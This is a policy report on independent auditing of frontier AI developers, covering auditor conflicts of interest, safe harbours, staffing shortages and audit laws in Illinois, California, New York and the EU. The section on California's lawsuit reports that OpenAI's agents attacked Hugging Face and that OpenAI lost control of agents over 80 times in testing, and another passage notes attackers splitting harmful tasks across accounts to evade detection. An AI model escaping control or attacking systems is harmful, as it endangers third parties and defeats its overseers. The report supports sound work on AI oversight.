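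Other standards concern the quality of the tests. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) explains that a network of government institutes published guidance on automated tests for third-party evaluators in July 2026. Such guidance should reduce errors from poor methods, but it does not remove conflicts of interest.

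### Shares, jobs and friendships

Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the companies they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would face a waiting period, with stricter rules at higher assurance levels.

The exception for junior team members reflects how small the field is. Many experts have worked for AI companies and hold shares that they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead auditor might then merely sign a report that the former employee wrote. Requiring the lead auditor to take personal responsibility for the findings would help, and the paper cites evidence that signatures improved financial audits.

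The ban on shares would also need to cover the audited company's competitors, because an evaluator who owns part of a rival could profit from a false fail.

Waiting periods can discourage evaluators from writing reports to win a job with a developer, but they make evaluation a less attractive career. Someone who couldn't join any AI developer for two years after an audit might decide not to become an auditor. A ban limited to companies the person had recently audited would be less of a deterrent and still address the clearest conflict of interest.

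Rules on money and jobs don't stop auditors from becoming friends with a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned in Krywko's article that embedded auditors come to see staff almost as friends. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people. The conversations that reveal how a company works may also make its auditor more sympathetic.

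There is weaker evidence that friendship biases evaluators than that having a client does, since the experiment by Moore and colleagues found no significant increase in bias with closer contact. Rotating evaluators is still a sensible precaution on long assignments, though each replacement will need time to learn how the company works.

### Legal protection for independent testers

Evaluators who have no contract with the developer may have to send requests that a model's terms of use forbid in order to test its safeguards, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. Fear of this may keep them from testing the model or publishing what they find, so a false pass can go unchallenged.

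A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop supported the idea. Software security already has legal protections, reporting systems and rewards for people who find flaws, but the organisers said general-purpose AI did not yet have comparable arrangements.

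Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers from lawsuits and account suspension, provided they report problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer most of this protection immediately by publishing rules for permitted tests and promising not to retaliate.

Outside testers can find some weaknesses that invited evaluators might miss. For example, an attacker might divide a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several accounts. A tester needs ordinary accounts to find out whether the developer would notice, and telling the developer about them beforehand could spoil the test.

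A safe harbour has to exclude criminals who claim to be researchers only after they are caught. Brundage and colleagues propose deciding disputed cases afterwards, according to whether the person followed the rules. That is reasonable, but it leaves honest testers unsure whether they are protected. Safe harbours also don't give anyone access to a model that a company uses only internally.

Contracted auditors may also need protection, because a developer could sue over a report that hurt its sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection but warn against leaving nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

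### When an audit protects the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and could neglect the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. The center's example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

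A narrow audit can do harm if others treat it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. Some people have proposed going further by shielding audited developers from liability.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million for harm caused by its model, and could halve that by spending $10 million on safeguards. The safeguards would save it $25 million, so they are worth buying. Now suppose a $500,000 audit removes all its liability. The developer would pay for the audit and have no financial reason to buy the safeguards, and people harmed by the model would get no compensation.

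Brundage and colleagues oppose giving broad legal protection in return for shallow audits. If lawmakers offer protection, they could limit it to the risks the auditor examined and require a high assurance level. Courts could treat an audit as one piece of evidence rather than a complete defence.

### Few evaluators, and models that developers control

The strongest practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff for evaluating frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. These figures may now be too low, since the field has grown more prominent.

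Embedded assessments need many of these people. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI is equivalent to 30–40% of its workforce in that estimate. The White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, has six signatories. If each hosted four organisations, as OpenAI plans to, and each organisation sent six people, they would need 144 evaluators, not counting those needed for back-checks.

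The shortage is worse in specialised fields. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Better staffing would not fix the evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex.

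If governments required thorough audits of every developer immediately, evaluators might work less carefully to meet the demand. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, and letting less experienced people do limited parts of an audit. They also want regular public reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is, so that requirements can grow with the supply.

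The other half of the objection is that developers control the models. They could refuse access if a reform might produce unwelcome verdicts, unless customers, insurers or the law give them a reason to accept the reform. Industry still prefers to decide when outsiders should be involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to the developer's own.

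Some reforms can go ahead despite both problems. Disclosing conflicts of interest, publishing contract terms and protecting independent testers require few additional evaluators. Assigning evaluators to developers requires an organisation to run the process, but the number of tests could stay the same. Back-checks can start with a small sample, while continuous oversight of every major developer will have to wait for more staff.

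The table shows what evaluators, developers or governments have tried so far.

| Distortion | Proposed remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator fears losing fees | A pooled fund selects and pays evaluators | Elsewhere, in Gujarat. In AI, only for research grants |
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator | An outside body assigns evaluators | Elsewhere, in Gujarat. In AI, a government institute has approved an evaluator, but its use was voluntary |
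| Nobody checks the evaluator's verdict | A second evaluator repeats some of the work | Elsewhere, in Gujarat. In AI, METR has reviewed developers' verdicts, but not routinely those of other evaluators |
| A narrow scope hides risks elsewhere in the company | Company-wide audits with a stated assurance level | In AI, only early examples at about AAL-1 |
| The developer controls methods or publication | Minimum contract terms, such as AEF-1 | In AI, voluntarily and with exceptions |
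| The evaluator owns shares or wants a job | Bans on shares and waiting periods | Elsewhere, in financial auditing. In AI, partly, through Anthropic's criteria and some agreements |
| Independent testers fear lawsuits or account bans | Safe harbours | Elsewhere, in software security. Not yet standard practice in AI |
| The developer hides a model or training run | Continuous checks of hardware and records (AAL-4) | Never tried in full on an AI developer |

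## Laws and voluntary agreements on outside assessment

Almost every outside assessment of an AI developer so far has depended on the developer's consent. Laws can require such assessments, but Illinois has the only US AI law that makes developers hire an outside auditor, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Other governments have regulated auditors, asked developers for reports or accepted voluntary promises.

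Five questions help to show how much any of these would improve verdicts:

- Who must undergo an assessment?
- Who chooses the assessor, and who pays?
- Does the assessor judge a model's safety, or the company's compliance with its own policy?
- What can the public read afterwards?
- Does anyone check the assessor's work?

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law's audit rules apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

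From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

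In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the audit rules don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, and they don't require developers to change auditors. Gujarat's old pollution audit system required a change after three years, but its reports were still unreliable. An Illinois auditor who wants to be rehired the next year will have a similar reason to be lenient.

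Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. That is a stronger right than evaluators usually get by negotiation, although the Act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the models. The developer can restrict auditors' note-taking, bind them to confidentiality and require them to work on its premises.

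The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, describe the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

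This should prevent redactions that readers don't know about. But the developer makes the redactions and writes the explanation, and the audit rules give the auditor no express right to dispute either in public. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

The Act does not require anyone to check the auditor's work. It does not provide for a second team to repeat any of the work or for the state to inspect a sample of audits.

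The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

An annual audit will also usually come too late to affect a given release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October, so one audit could cover several verdicts that the company had already acted on. The audit could still improve the procedure for the next model.

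### How a company can comply and still be wrong

Suppose a company's policy is to give a model 20 hacking tasks, with 10 million tokens for each, and to treat the model as below the threshold if it solves fewer than ten. The model solves six, so the company passes it. An auditor confirms that the company followed its policy exactly: staff used the right model, tasks and budget, counted the results correctly and obtained the required approvals.

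The same model solves 14 when given 100 million tokens per task, which a criminal group could afford. The verdict is therefore a false pass, even though everything in the audit report is true.

Validating the verdict would mean checking whether 10 million tokens was enough, probably by running the tasks again with more. A compliance audit doesn't require this, because it takes the company's policy as the standard. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is a real change, but it wouldn't validate the verdict in this example, where the process did work as intended.

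Compliance audits can catch other failures. If staff had cut the token budget to 1 million to meet a launch date, the auditor should notice. Auditors can also find missing records, skipped tests and releases that nobody had authority to approve.

Audits may encourage developers to make their policies vaguer. The Illinois law requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds. A company that promises a 100-million-token test for every model risks a bad audit if it misses one, but it can hardly fail if it promises only "appropriate" testing. Developers must publish any material change to their policy with a justification, so readers could at least see when a developer replaces a specific promise with a vague one.

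The section that auditors check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether a published "below the threshold" verdict was true. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so an honest but mistaken pass would probably not break the law. The auditor might still have to judge whether the company's reasoning was sound, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. Nobody yet knows whether auditors will read the ban that way.

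### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which developers can then choose to hire. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, which are the skills needed to validate a verdict.

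However, the legislature narrowed its definition of an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text and earlier drafts. One draft defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version had also included "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

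The rules on money also became weaker. A draft excluded any organisation that depended financially on the company it assessed. The enacted criteria rule out only operational and management dependence. They allow the assessed company to pay the organisation at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result and financial relationships don't affect the organisation's judgement. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore still qualify. The criteria don't mention free computing credits, such as those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

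The bill's liability provisions did improve as it was revised. In an early draft, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or damage. The next version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so a shallow audit can't give a developer immunity.

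From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit in California to register with the state first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, or have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. People who held a relevant job at a company in the previous 12 months can't audit it, and auditors may not negotiate for a job there during the audit.

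This closes one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the industry's own standard, which doesn't cover pending job offers. But the final version of AB 1405 dropped a draft rule that barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job there can wait until the report is finished to seek one.

The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list any gaps in the evidence or access, including any caused by the company withholding records, but outsiders might not see that list.

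California comes closer than Illinois to checking auditors' work. Anyone can report misconduct, auditors may not punish employees who report it, and the state can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry. But these checks start with a complaint, which a lenient auditor and a satisfied client have no reason to make.

SB 813 establishes who can call themselves a state-designated evaluator. A press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it less accurately as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" of AI. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, calls the two laws a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

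### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is similar to the Illinois law but does not require an audit. Both laws require developers to adopt and publish a safety policy, issue transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with the state (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

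The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in New York's amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Many of the same companies will therefore fall under both laws, and New York officials will be able to read the audit reports that Illinois requires those companies to publish.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft in Congress. DLA Piper explains that it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire to audit them. Developers would still choose their auditors, as in Illinois, but Illinois does not provide for supervision of those auditors. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules included audits at least substantially equivalent to those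 in its law.

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, pledging to have internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. OpenAI has presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling it. One of the four, Goodfire, is doing work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If that work counts toward the pledge, the pledge requires very little.

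The government has been preparing a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell what a favourable government review would mean.

### The European Union

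The EU comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model itself. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks, but they may do all of this themselves.

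Outside evaluators have a larger role in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories can skip the outside tests if they look for qualified evaluators and find none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The exception for similar models saves scarce expert time, but if the earlier model passed wrongly, the next one could too. Anthropic's comparisons between its own models carry the same risk.

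The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to justify that. Signatories have to give the public only summaries, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. In the hacking example, the experts could rerun the tasks with 100 million tokens and discover the false pass. Such evaluations could serve as a back-check on both the developer and its evaluators, although the Act doesn't require the AI Office to run them on a regular sample of models.

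### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also use laws that apply to any business after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

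California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that it would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general's office. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) carries the full response.

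METR's agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July, but a court could examine it. A court may have to look at what OpenAI knew then to decide whether the attack was foreseeable. It can compel the company to produce documents and witnesses.

However, lawsuits are a poor way to find false passes because they are slow and usually start after somebody has noticed harm. This one is more about OpenAI's conduct and public statements than about whether any particular model should have passed a test.

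The suit could also make developers less candid. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure is based on OpenAI's own reports to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the state uses such reports against a company, other developers may investigate incidents less or define them more narrowly. But liability for misleading statements also gives developers a reason not to describe a weak test as proof of safety.

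The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders would probably matter more to the company.

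### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that developers can refuse or limit voluntary ones. OpenAI gave its assessors less access than it had promised, with no legal consequence. A legal duty also applies to every company above the law's threshold, so a careful developer doesn't put itself at a disadvantage by admitting auditors. And it creates steady demand for audits, which could persuade more people to train as evaluators.

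The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as drafted, arguing that AI auditing lacked objective standards. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The final law requires auditors to describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of their methods, and to follow widely recognised industry standards to the extent that appropriate ones exist.

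Bennett's objection applies more strongly to validating verdicts than to auditing compliance. There is no agreed standard for how much elicitation is enough, but an auditor can already check a company's conduct against its written policy. That may partly explain why legislators in both states settled on compliance.

Cost was another concern. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, noted in a letter about AB 1405 that audits are expensive and the audit industry is still developing. Cost is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers. Even a $600,000 audit, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for their most basic level, would be about 0.1% of the minimum revenue for coverage. The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious, because all the developers covered by Illinois will need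 an auditor in the same year.

AI companies have sought to shape audit requirements rather than simply oppose them. Rewind 93.5 reports that Illinois legislators amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The legislature also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Those requests are reasonable, and clearer qualifications should improve the audits. But protecting proprietary information also gives developers grounds to redact evidence, and much of the evidence behind a safety verdict is proprietary.

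A compulsory audit could also mislead customers and courts, who may take "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe even if the auditor never tested it. Illinois could reduce this risk by making auditors state prominently that they did not validate the developer's verdicts. A more ambitious rule would require rechecking a random sample of those verdicts.

The table compares the five answers for each instrument.

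| Instrument | Who must undergo outside assessment? | Who chooses and pays? | What does the assessor judge? | What is public? | Who checks the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's own policy | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody routinely |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A developer that wants an audit | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Information about auditors, but not necessarily their reports | The state, mainly after complaints |
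| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit required | No audit required | The developer's own policy and transparency reports | No audit required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | The developer chooses and would normally pay | The model's systemic risks | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The AI Office can evaluate the model again, but need not |
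| White House Accord | Six companies, by voluntary pledge | The company chooses, and payment varies | Varies by agreement | Varies by agreement | No routine check announced |
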